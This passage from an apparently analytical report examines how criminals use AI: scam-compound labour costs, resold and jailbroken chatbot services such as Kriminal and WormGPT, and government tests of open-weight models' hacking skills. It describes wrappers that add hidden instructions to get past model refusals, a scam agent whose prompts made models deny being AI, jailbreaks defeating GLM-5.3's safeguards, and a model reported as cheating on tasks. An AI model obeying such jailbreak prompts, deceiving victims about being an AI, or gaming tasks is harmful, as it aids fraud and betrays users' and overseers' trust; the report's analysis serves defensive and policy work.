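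The developers' safeguards did not stop the agent. The researchers gave its instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked them 300 times whether they were AI, and the models denied it every time. The researchers also ran three moderation filters on 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues. One filter, Llama Guard 3, had caught 97.6 per cent of tax scams, but none of the three correctly identified any of the dialogues. The few messages they flagged were all innocent.

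The filters failed because a friendly chat contains nothing criminal until someone asks for money, and by then a human specialist has usually taken over. So a hosted model has less of a safety advantage against scams than against hacking, where the requests can look suspicious. But the test covered only filters that check one message at a time. A provider can also compare accounts, and hundreds of users with the same invented life story would be much easier to spot.

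### What a message costs

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam compounds had not fully automated mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly wage | $1,200 | Salary promised and paid in the Laos case |
| Conversations at once | 24 | The study says "dozens" |
| Worker's messages per conversation per day | 20 | Half of the 40 daily turns in a typical invented dialogue from the study |
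| Messages in a 30-day month | 14,400 | 24 × 20 × 30 |
| **Wage cost per message** | **8.3 cents** | $1,200 ÷ 14,400 |

The wage comes from a single case and may not be typical. The worker, whom Al Jazeera's *Abused, exploited* calls Khobby, said each person in his compound had 10 to 15 phones. The number of messages is even less certain because it comes from model-written dialogues, although experts on these scams checked a sample.

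AI is cheaper than a fully paid worker if it can produce a message for less than 8.3 cents. Suppose the model has to read 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) of backstory, instructions and earlier chat for each reply, at $3 per million tokens. That comes to 1.5 cents. An agent like the one in the study also calls the model for other jobs, and if these triple the bill, a message costs 4.5 cents. These prices and quantities are only illustrative, but with them the AI would do a month's work for $648, which is less than a fully paid worker costs.

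Forced labour weakens the case for automation because the employer can push wages down almost as far as it likes, and sometimes takes in more money from a worker than it pays out. If fines and deductions leave the worker with $400 a month, the wage cost falls to 2.8 cents per message, and the worker is cheaper than the AI. Compounds can also charge captives for their release. OHCHR heard of one who had to pay more than $3,000 to leave and of another whose captors demanded a $30,000 ransom. That ransom, if paid, would exceed the $21,600 promised over an 18-month contract at $1,200 a month.

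The calculation leaves out food, dormitories, guards, recruiters' fees and bribes, all of which make workers more expensive. An automated operation would avoid most of these costs, though it would have to pay engineers. But a company that has already paid for its buildings saves little by emptying them, and a landlord who profits from rent and overpriced groceries has a strong reason to keep them full. None of this applies to the romance fraudsters who work alone and discuss their work on forums, because AI saves them their own time.

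Wages also matter less than they first appear to, because a worker paid $1,200 a month may bring in about $12,000. Replacing him with a free model would reduce profit if the model brought in 15 per cent less, while an AI tool that helped him bring in 10 per cent more would add as much profit as not paying him at all. A manager who understood this would first use AI to improve workers' conversations through better translation and more fluent replies, which is what the insiders describe.

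If AI persuaded people two and a half times as often as workers do, the extra income would easily exceed the cost of the model. Either managers doubt that AI is that persuasive, or they would struggle to handle the additional victims. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists handle the final stage. In the Myanmar division, fewer than 40 people covered that stage, management, laundering and technology combined, so twice as many trusting victims might have had to wait.

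### Fewer captives or more fraud

So far AI has made each worker more productive, which need not reduce demand for them. Suppose a tool lets one person manage 48 conversations instead of 24. If a company has run out of promising targets, or of specialists to close the deals, it can do the same business with half its staff. If it still has room to grow, it will keep everyone and try to double its income, and it may recruit more people because each worker now brings in more money.

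Recent figures suggest that scam operations still have room to grow. UNODC's loss estimate for 2025 is well above its estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023 (UNODC, 2024), although the two do not cover the same countries. AI translation also lets compounds target victims in new places and use workers who don't speak the victims' language. OHCHR cites evidence that traffickers use AI to search social media for people with money or job problems, whom they then approach with false offers of work.

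If AI replaced workers outright, traffickers would need to recruit fewer people for scams. People already held in the compounds might not go free, because their captors could still ransom them, sell them or force them into other work. OHCHR reports that captors already force some of them into prostitution. Fraud would probably grow, since an operator could run more scam conversations without finding, housing and guarding more people.

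Police would also find automated scams harder to stop. A compound for 10,000 people is visible from the air, and survivors can testify about it. Gressel and colleagues expect raids to speed up automation by making forced labour riskier and more expensive. GI-TOC already sees a possible shift from large sites to small, connected groups, and some members could work from anywhere with a smartphone. UNODC expects criminal groups to adopt AI agents that find victims, talk to them and help steal and launder their cryptocurrency, according to NDTV (2026).

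None of this has to happen quickly. GI-TOC suggests watching legal call centres, where AI is already changing how people work but human staff still seem to have an advantage. Blockchain payments are another indicator. Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting and similar scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven uses this drop to show that many of the scammers are in East and South-East Asia. The drop also suggests that income still depends on people being at work, though those people could be specialists or launderers rather than the workers who chat with victims. If models took over most of the conversations, the drop should shrink.

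## The market for criminal AI services

The developers of TokenLover and Haotian built AI into products for particular crimes. Other sellers offer the AI itself, usually as a chatbot that will supposedly answer any request. Almost none have trained their own model. Most sell access to legitimate companies' models, and some take the money and deliver nothing.

### What is for sale

Many criminal chatbots are wrappers, meaning websites or Telegram bots that pass each question to a mainstream hosted model. The wrapper adds hidden instructions intended to get around the model's refusals. The seller pays the model's provider for the answers and charges the customer more.

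Other sellers offer accounts with the mainstream providers. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller called CyberThreat who offered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. An API key is a code that lets a program use a hosted model and identifies the account to bill. If the key is stolen, its owner pays for the thief's use. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), stolen access and free tools often remain the default at the cheap end of the market. Hughes and colleagues also found an active trade in accounts, partly because forum users soon reach their usage limits. The provider's safeguards still apply to a resold account, so it mainly suits people whose requests look innocent.

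A third group of sellers runs adapted open-weight models. Luciferus, which Sophos found on the Exploit forum in August 2026, may be one such service. Its seller claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that the service uses Qwen. When the researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control another person's computer, it supplied code, which they did not run. Subscriptions cost $35 to $75 a month on the forum but $22 to $47.14 on the seller's website. Each website price is about 37 per cent lower, which may reflect a discount or a currency conversion, but Sophos does not explain the difference.

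Finally, some offers are outright frauds. In *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal chatbots, Lin, Liao and colleagues paid for ten services but never got access to three. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in fake offers of Claude access in the first half of 2026.

### Where a customer's money goes

Kriminal is a wrapper advertised as "the AI that answers everything". The security company ThreatDown identified Kriminal's suppliers from the code that the service's website sends to every visitor's browser. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that this code names the suppliers and links to the pages where Kriminal's operators top up their credit.

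Kriminal's cheapest paid plan costs $12.99 a month for about 200 messages. Customers pay in cryptocurrency through NowPayments, a checkout service that does not ask who they are. When a customer asks a question, Kriminal adds its hidden instructions and forwards everything to Grok. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, charges the operators for the answer from a balance they keep with it. Some specialised requests go through OpenRouter, a legitimate intermediary, to models such as Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. Kriminal also offers Claude at 15 cents a message, compared with 10 cents for Grok, but the code does not show how it gets access to Claude.

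Nobody outside the business knows how much of the $12.99 reaches SpaceXAI. At 1.5 cents per message, the illustrative price used earlier for a scam conversation, 200 messages would cost the operators $3, leaving about $10 for other expenses and profit.

The business may still be tiny. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular criminal AI tools, but its homepage lists only 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, or an average of eight messages each. At 10 cents a message, revenue would be $1,840. Unused subscriptions and extras, such as files on named people for up to 90 cents each, would add to this, but the operators may have inflated the figures.

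ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. This is truer of NowPayments than of SpaceXAI, which receives the same block of hidden instructions with every request. SpaceXAI could presumably search for that text and close Kriminal's accounts, although the operators could reword the text and open new ones. Grok's terms ban jailbreaking and reselling its answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), neither company had said publicly as of August 2026 whether it had acted against the accounts.

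### The services of 2023

Lin and colleagues studied the first wave of criminal chatbots. In 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, they found 25 advertisements for 14 paid services. They also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can build a chatbot on an existing model. The free chatbots make up 93 per cent of their headline figure of 212 services.

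The researchers traced these services to eight underlying models, or backends. Four were from OpenAI, two were from Anthropic, and two were open-weight. But the researchers could identify or infer the backends of only seven of the 14 paid services, and they never gained access to five of the other seven.

The services were fragile because they relied on somebody else's models. Of the nine paid services that Lin and colleagues had been able to try, only four still worked in March 2024. Three stopped working because OpenAI retired the older models they used, and two because their websites shut down.

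The best-known paid service was WormGPT, which cost €109 a month. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that its creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, began adding restrictions when customers tried to use it for ransomware and phishing. He closed it in August 2023 after intense publicity. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to WormGPT between 20 July and 12 September, some of it after the closure. WormGPT was also one of three services that took the researchers' money without giving them access, and other buyers made the same complaint. The income therefore shows demand for a criminal chatbot, but not that customers got one that worked.

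Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* found that many criminals on forums doubted these services from the beginning. Some sellers eventually agreed. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum post from people who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot and were withdrawing it. The researchers do not name the product and altered the post's wording to protect its writers. The writers called the product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a freely available model. They added that anyone could get the same results or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

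The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product ended because criminals can't enforce a trademark. Rapid7 reports that later versions share no code with the first. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a version that appeared on BreachForums in February 2025 and seems to have been a wrapper around Grok.

### What the services run on now

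Rapid7 and ThreatDown both concluded in 2026 that criminal AI services rarely have their own models. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) says that the most active tools rent leading models from mainstream providers, and treats the growing use of open-weight models on people's own computers as a separate trend. Rapid7 describes a more mixed market, in which adapted open-weight models also power services for sale, and some of the most expensive sellers claim to host their own systems. Neither company gives the share of services that use each kind of model.

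Individual cases fit Rapid7's description better. Nytheon AI uses several open models, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix examined a service called DarkGPT in 2026 but could not determine whether it was a wrapper or a modified local model.

| Service | What it seems to run on | Basis |
|---|---|---|
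| WormGPT copy (2025) | Grok | Its hidden instructions |
| Nytheon AI | Several open models | Investigation by Cato Networks |
| Kriminal (2026) | Mainly Grok | Suppliers named in its website's code |
| Luciferus (2026) | Possibly Qwen | Low-confidence assessment by Sophos |
| DarkGPT (2026) | Unknown | Trellix could not tell |

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. In its announcement, ThreatDown warns readers that they have six months left to prepare and invites them to download its report. However, ThreatDown based its main finding about Kriminal on code that anyone could check, and the finding contradicts the claim by Kriminal's seller to have a special criminal model.

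Claims about popularity deserve more suspicion. Rapid7 calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy but gives no sales or user figures, and FraudGPT was another of the services that took Lin and colleagues' money and delivered nothing. Publicity can also make a product seem more established than it is. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that media around the world had picked up Xanthorox's name a few months after its first open advertisements in February 2025. In 2026 Rapid7 still thought Xanthorox's claims should be treated with caution.

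### Why bad products drive out good ones

A criminal who buys a stolen card soon finds out whether it works, but it is much harder to tell which model is behind a chatbot or whether another model would have given a better answer.

The best evidence that buyers may not get the model they pay for comes from a grey market used by academics. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. The study tested three of the resellers on 24 combinations of seller and model. Answers from 11 of these failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic responses. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. The identity test is not conclusive, and a failure does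 not prove that a seller deliberately substituted a cheaper model. But computer scientists relied on these services for published research, and fraudsters are unlikely to check more carefully.

Price is also a poor guide to quality. Among the services in *Malla*, DarkGPT charged $0.78 for 50 messages and was one of the best at writing malicious code, while BLACKHATGPT charged $199 a month and never gave the researchers access.

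In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market. Suppose a good criminal chatbot is worth $60 a month to its user and costs $40 to run, while a bad one is worth $10 and costs $5. If half the services are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value of $35. Good sellers then lose at least $5 a month on each customer and leave. Once buyers realise that only bad services remain, they pay no more than $10, but bad sellers can still make a profit. In this example, good services can survive only if they make up at least 60 per cent of the market.

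Older criminal markets have partial remedies for cheating by sellers. One is escrow, in which a guarantee marketplace holds the payment until delivery. This would have helped customers who paid for WormGPT and received nothing. But the seller of a chatbot has delivered something as soon as it answers a question, and can switch to a cheaper model once the escrow agent has released the money.

Reputation helps buyers if sellers want to keep their names, but many AI sellers don't. Rapid7 describes a stream of "scam-of-the-month" services that change names after a failure. Feedback can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues found no reports of fraud on the services' own listing pages, although buyers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkBERT complained elsewhere. Sophos notes that other forum users quickly endorsed CyberThreat, a newcomer with no track record. People who endorse a new seller may be honest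 customers or accomplices.

Some sellers let buyers try a criminal chatbot for free. In 2023 some gave out free samples, known as vouch copies. DarkGPT now offers three free questions in its Telegram advertisements, and Kriminal has a limited free plan. A few questions are enough to show whether a chatbot will discuss a forbidden subject, which may be all a beginner wants to know, but not whether its code will work in a real attack or whether paying customers get the same model. Buyers who subscribe monthly can limit their loss to one payment if the product turns out to be poor.

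The customers who can best judge the quality of criminal AI services need them least. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings from three forums and found skilled users explaining how to build free local substitutes for the paid services. If these users leave the market, sellers have even less reason to offer good services.

### A few large suppliers or many small ones

One or a few suppliers dominate some criminal services, as Tycoon 2FA once dominated rented phishing. AI might also concentrate supply, because it lets a capable group do work it used to buy from others. A criminal who depends on five suppliers, each of whom delivers nine times out of ten, gets everything he needs only 59 per cent of the time. If AI lets his group do three of those jobs itself without fail, this rises to 81 per cent. More reliable groups would then attract customers from weaker ones, until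 a few developers supplied AI tools to everyone else.

That last step depends on customers recognising the most reliable product. In the present market they often can't, so a developer with a better chatbot may struggle to win customers from a competitor that advertises more effectively.

The opposing argument is that free models make it easy to become a supplier. A seller needs only a website, a way to take payments and a model someone else trained. The security company ReliaQuest found that most criminals on the forums it reviewed were trying to get more out of existing models because this was cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own. Wrappers also make entry easy, so open-weight models are not the only cause.

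The evidence so far suggests that the market is easy to enter. Lin and colleagues found 11 sellers behind the 14 paid services and 163 owners behind the 198 free chatbots. One seller had posted 11 of the 25 advertisements, but that does not show that it had most of the customers. In 2026 Rapid7 still found a volatile market full of short-lived brands. New services keep appearing. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes one of them, MessiahGPT, whose claims Trellix could not verify.

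Prices are weaker evidence. The cheapest monthly subscription in *Malla* cost $64.98, compared with $12.99 for Kriminal in 2026. But Kriminal limits the number of messages, and its standard price is 10 cents a message, the same as FreedomGPT, a service in the 2023 study. Low prices could also mean that buyers have learned to expect little from these services.

Supply is more concentrated among the legitimate developers whose models the sellers use than among the sellers themselves. Kriminal and at least one version of WormGPT, for example, both appear to run on Grok. The developer of a hosted model can therefore disrupt several criminal brands at once, as OpenAI did when it retired its older models, but the sellers can move to another model.

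A few criminal suppliers could still dominate services that do more than answer questions. Tycoon 2FA's customers paid for hosting and constant maintenance, and could tell within days if either failed. Rapid7 says that professional AI systems can cost thousands of dollars, and that their value lies in the operator's reliability and in how well they work with phishing kits and ransomware. It expects sellers to combine more of these functions in one product. A reliable operator could build a lasting lead even if every rival had the same model.

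## What open weights add to criminals' supply of AI

Criminals can already use closed models through ordinary accounts, stolen keys or wrappers such as Kriminal. Open-weight models add to that supply only if they are cheaper, better or less risky for criminals to use, which depends partly on whose computers they run on.

### Three ways to use a model

People often picture an open-weight model running on its user's own machine, but many companies host such models and charge for them by the token, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for theirs. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in summer 2026, for instance, its licence let third parties run the model on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed. A criminal therefore has three options:

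| | Closed model | Open-weight model on a company's servers | Open-weight model on own or rented hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Highest per task | Often much lower | Expensive to set up, then mostly electricity or rent |
| Quality | Best, but it may refuse | Some months behind | The same, if the hardware is powerful enough |
| Privacy | The developer can read requests | The host can read requests | No AI company sees the requests |
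| Reliability | Professional upkeep, but the developer can change or retire the model | Professional upkeep and a choice of hosts | The user does the upkeep, and the model stays the same |
| Risk of being cut off | The developer can close the account | A host can close the account, but another may offer the same model | Only if the user loses the machine |
| Risk of being identified | Account, payment and internet address | Account, payment and internet address | Purchase or rental records, and files on the machine |

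The value of privacy depends on the crime. A romance scammer gains little from hiding messages that look like friendly chat, but someone asking for ransomware gains a lot. Even then, a private model hides requests only from AI companies. The hacker in Addis Ababa gave himself away through his own session records, which could also have happened with an open-weight model.

### AISI's tests of July 2026

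AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on two kinds of hacking test. One was a set of 70 tasks that each tested a single skill, such as cryptography or working out how a program functions. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

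At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was new.

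AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network test less weight because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks.

The open-weight models were also cheaper:

| What the money bought | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
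| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| A 100-million-token attempt on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much per task as Opus 4.5. This comparison leaves out the difficult tasks. On the network, the $1.19 attempt didn't get as far. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

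These are also prices for hosted access, so a criminal gets the saving without buying a computer, but doesn't get the privacy of running the model on their own hardware. Publishing the weights probably helps keep such prices low, because a developer who charged far more than the model costs to run would lose customers to other hosts.

AISI also notes that real attacks would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only hacking, so the results don't show how well these models would write phishing emails or keep up a false romance.

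### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Later in July, AISI examined Kimi K3 together with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 never used one to take full control of the target, whereas the best models did so with 20 of the 41 on average.

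Kimi K3 was more dependable than its predecessors over long tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found that Kimi K3 kept track of an attack through repeated setbacks, while GLM-5.2 had often got through the early stages of the challenges but finished none of them.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was better at the task that Kimi K3 had failed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, concludes that the model can build complete attacks on software flaws without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of this ability. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).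 A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices (Le Fil IA, *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu*, 2026).

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight rivals as dangerous, but others reached similar conclusions. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, a record for an openly available model.

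Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes some of the model's successes as cheating. An agent that takes shortcuts could ruin a criminal's extortion attempt, as JadePuffer's agent did when it failed to save the key.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before publishing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI nevertheless found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. The model might have done even better with the removed data, or the removal might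 have mainly affected its ability to write attacks on particular flaws, which AISI did not test.

The new networks were better protected than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus and other basic protection; the attacker starts inside | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 2 of 10 |
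| Harder version; the attacker starts outside with no password | Completed in 1 of 10 | Not completed; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| "Zero Energy", with no known way in | Not completed in 12 attempts | Not completed in 12 attempts |

There were too few attempts for the small differences between the models to be meaningful. A successful attempt by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but most attempts failed. If failures cost as much as successes, an attacker would spend about $140 for each success on the first network and $420 on the harder one. Even $420 is slightly less than the $439 that criminals pay on average for access to a victim's network, and it buys control of the network as well as access. However, a real company might notice the failed attempts, which the simulated companies had no way of doing.

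### What the lag means to a criminal

Estimates of the lag vary with the models and abilities compared. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data on general ability, and the research group Epoch AI used its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate hacking index to place GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
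| AISI, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models up to October 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 4.5 months |

The last figure covers the time up to October, when Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers. The company released the weights in November, so anyone who wanted a private copy waited about five months.

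The number of months by which open-weight models lag closed ones is a poor measure of how much harm they can do. The lag was about the same in December as in July, but open-weight models have now matched a large jump in ability that closed models made in the spring. Another jump may follow, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and AISI expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027.

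For some crimes the lag may not exist. The government institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. A criminal has to choose between a better closed model that may refuse and an open-weight model that lags slightly behind but probably won't. If closed models reliably block his request, the open-weight model may be the best he can get on the day it comes out.

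Safeguards differ greatly between open-weight and closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even though AISI used Moonshot's hosted version unmodified. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, including closed models, but some closed models take far more effort to defeat. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work as the other.

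Much criminal work never triggers these safeguards, though. Claude refused the hacker in Addis Ababa only a few times, and workers in scam compounds use ChatGPT for translation and polite conversation. Closed models do tasks like these, usually better than open-weight models, so criminals have little reason to switch except price.

### Models advertised without safeguards

Criminals can get open-weight models whose trained refusals other people have already removed. Many of these altered copies are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. NCITE, an American terrorism research centre, counted more than 6,000 of them there, according to Puresource News. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 in July 2026 in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. These models had over 22 million downloads in 30 days.

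That total doesn't measure how many criminals, or even how many people, use the models. It can overstate the number of users because automated systems may download the same model again whenever they start up on a new server, and one person may try a dozen versions. It can also understate the number, because a criminal who downloads a model once can copy it for friends or put it behind a service with hundreds of customers.

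Many users also have lawful reasons. The developer of a popular tool for altering models says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). He is defending his own work, but Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who is worried about these models, also accepts that they help professionals investigate flaws. Other people dislike being refused. The 22 million downloads would mean 22,000 crimes if one in a thousand led to a crime, or 22 if one in a million did, and the total doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

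Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not necessarily break this rule, because its maker may not have designed it for those purposes. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other unrestricted models in November, and that other uploaders openly promoted theirs for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one and left the rest.

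Removing a model doesn't delete the copies people already have, but it might still deter beginners, who depend on finding something ready to use. Woodward similarly says that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but the website lets everybody skip that work.

The altered models also have some of the faults of the paid chatbots. Uploaders describe and often test their own products, and a model that answers every question may still give bad answers. But the models are free to download, so disappointed users lose time but no money.

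### Who can afford the hardware

Between January and February 2026, researchers at Check Point followed criminals' discussions about running models on their own machines. The hardware cost from $5,000 to more than $50,000. This is a fixed cost, meaning that the owner pays it however little he uses the machine. Electricity and upkeep are running costs, which rise with use. A customer of a hosted model has only running costs, so owning a machine makes sense only for a heavy user:

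tasks needed per month = (F ÷ L) ÷ (p − v)

F is the price of the hardware, L is the number of months it lasts, p is the price of a task on a hosted model, and v is the running cost of a task on the owner's machine.

A criminal who buys a $24,000 machine that lasts two years spends $1,000 a month on it, excluding running costs. He breaks even at about 163 tasks a month if he would otherwise pay GLM-5.2's price of $6.12 a task, and at about 3,570 if he would otherwise use DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28 a task. Few criminals have that much work for a model, though privacy might justify the extra expense.

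The best open-weight models would not fit on such a machine. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, about as much as 19 specialised processors with 80 gigabytes each.

A shared service can spread that expense over many buyers. Suppose the equipment for a very large model costs $480,000 and lasts two years. A single user would pay $20,000 a month, but each of 1,000 subscribers would pay $20 plus running costs. A shared machine also sits idle less often and can process several customers' requests at once.

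Criminal services may struggle to reach that size. With 150 subscribers, roughly the number Microsoft estimated for RaccoonO365, the same equipment would cost each subscriber $133 a month, more than most criminal chatbots charge. Check Point saw early signs of criminals with local models offering to generate forbidden material for others, but noted that similar services had mostly failed to deliver. Users of a shared service also lose much of the privacy that makes a local model attractive, because the operator can read their requests and police can seize the server.

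Legal businesses can reach the necessary scale more easily. According to Gizmodo, one start-up in Palo Alto sells access to a model based on GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, and advertises it for offensive security work that other models refuse. The service costs $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). Subscriptions can spread the cost of the hardware across security testers and anyone else who signs up. But the authorities can make a company with an office and a bank account keep records and close customers' accounts, so economies of scale push criminals back towards businesses that the authorities can reach.

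The other way to avoid a large fixed cost is to rent the machine, as The Gentlemen did for their copy of Qwen. A group that needs a model for only two days after each theft has no reason to buy the machine.

### Have newer models overtaken the criminals' complaints?

The criminals Check Point observed were trying local models mainly to escape moderation and account bans, and most were disappointed. They complained that the models made things up and could take in only a limited amount of text at once. They hoped to adapt models to their own purposes but had not yet done so. Even experienced sellers of hacking tools called self-hosting "more of a burden than something productive". Commercial models were better value despite their restrictions. One developer produced the most impressive criminal software in Check Point's report, an 88,000-line framework called VoidLink, in less than a week using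 a commercial AI programming tool.

The complaint about the quality of open-weight models is now out of date for the largest ones. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out after February, and each did something in tests that its open-weight predecessors could not. Criminals can also get models that others have already altered, so fewer have to adapt one themselves.

The complaint about cost still applies, and cost has probably become a bigger problem for the best models. Someone with a $5,000 machine still has to use a small model, which may be unreliable, as the smaller one was in Raz and colleagues' 2025 ransomware experiment. Small models have improved since then, but nobody has repeated the Addis Ababa attacks with one to test Uren's view that a home computer would now be enough.

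So far there is little sign of the most capable models in serious crime. Blanco reports that on 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is a short time, and victims often disclose attacks late or never. An attack using a privately run copy would also be unusually hard to attribute. Anthropic can search its records for misuse of Claude, but Z.ai has no records of what people do with their copies of GLM-5.3, and Check Point warns that AI leaves no recognisable trace in the finished code.

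## How much criminals use AI: the evidence compared

Nobody counts the crimes committed with AI. Researchers read what criminals write on forums, recover the logs that AI tools leave on attackers' computers, investigate break-ins, or rely on what AI companies publish about the users they ban. These methods cover different people, which explains some of the disagreement about how much AI helps criminals.

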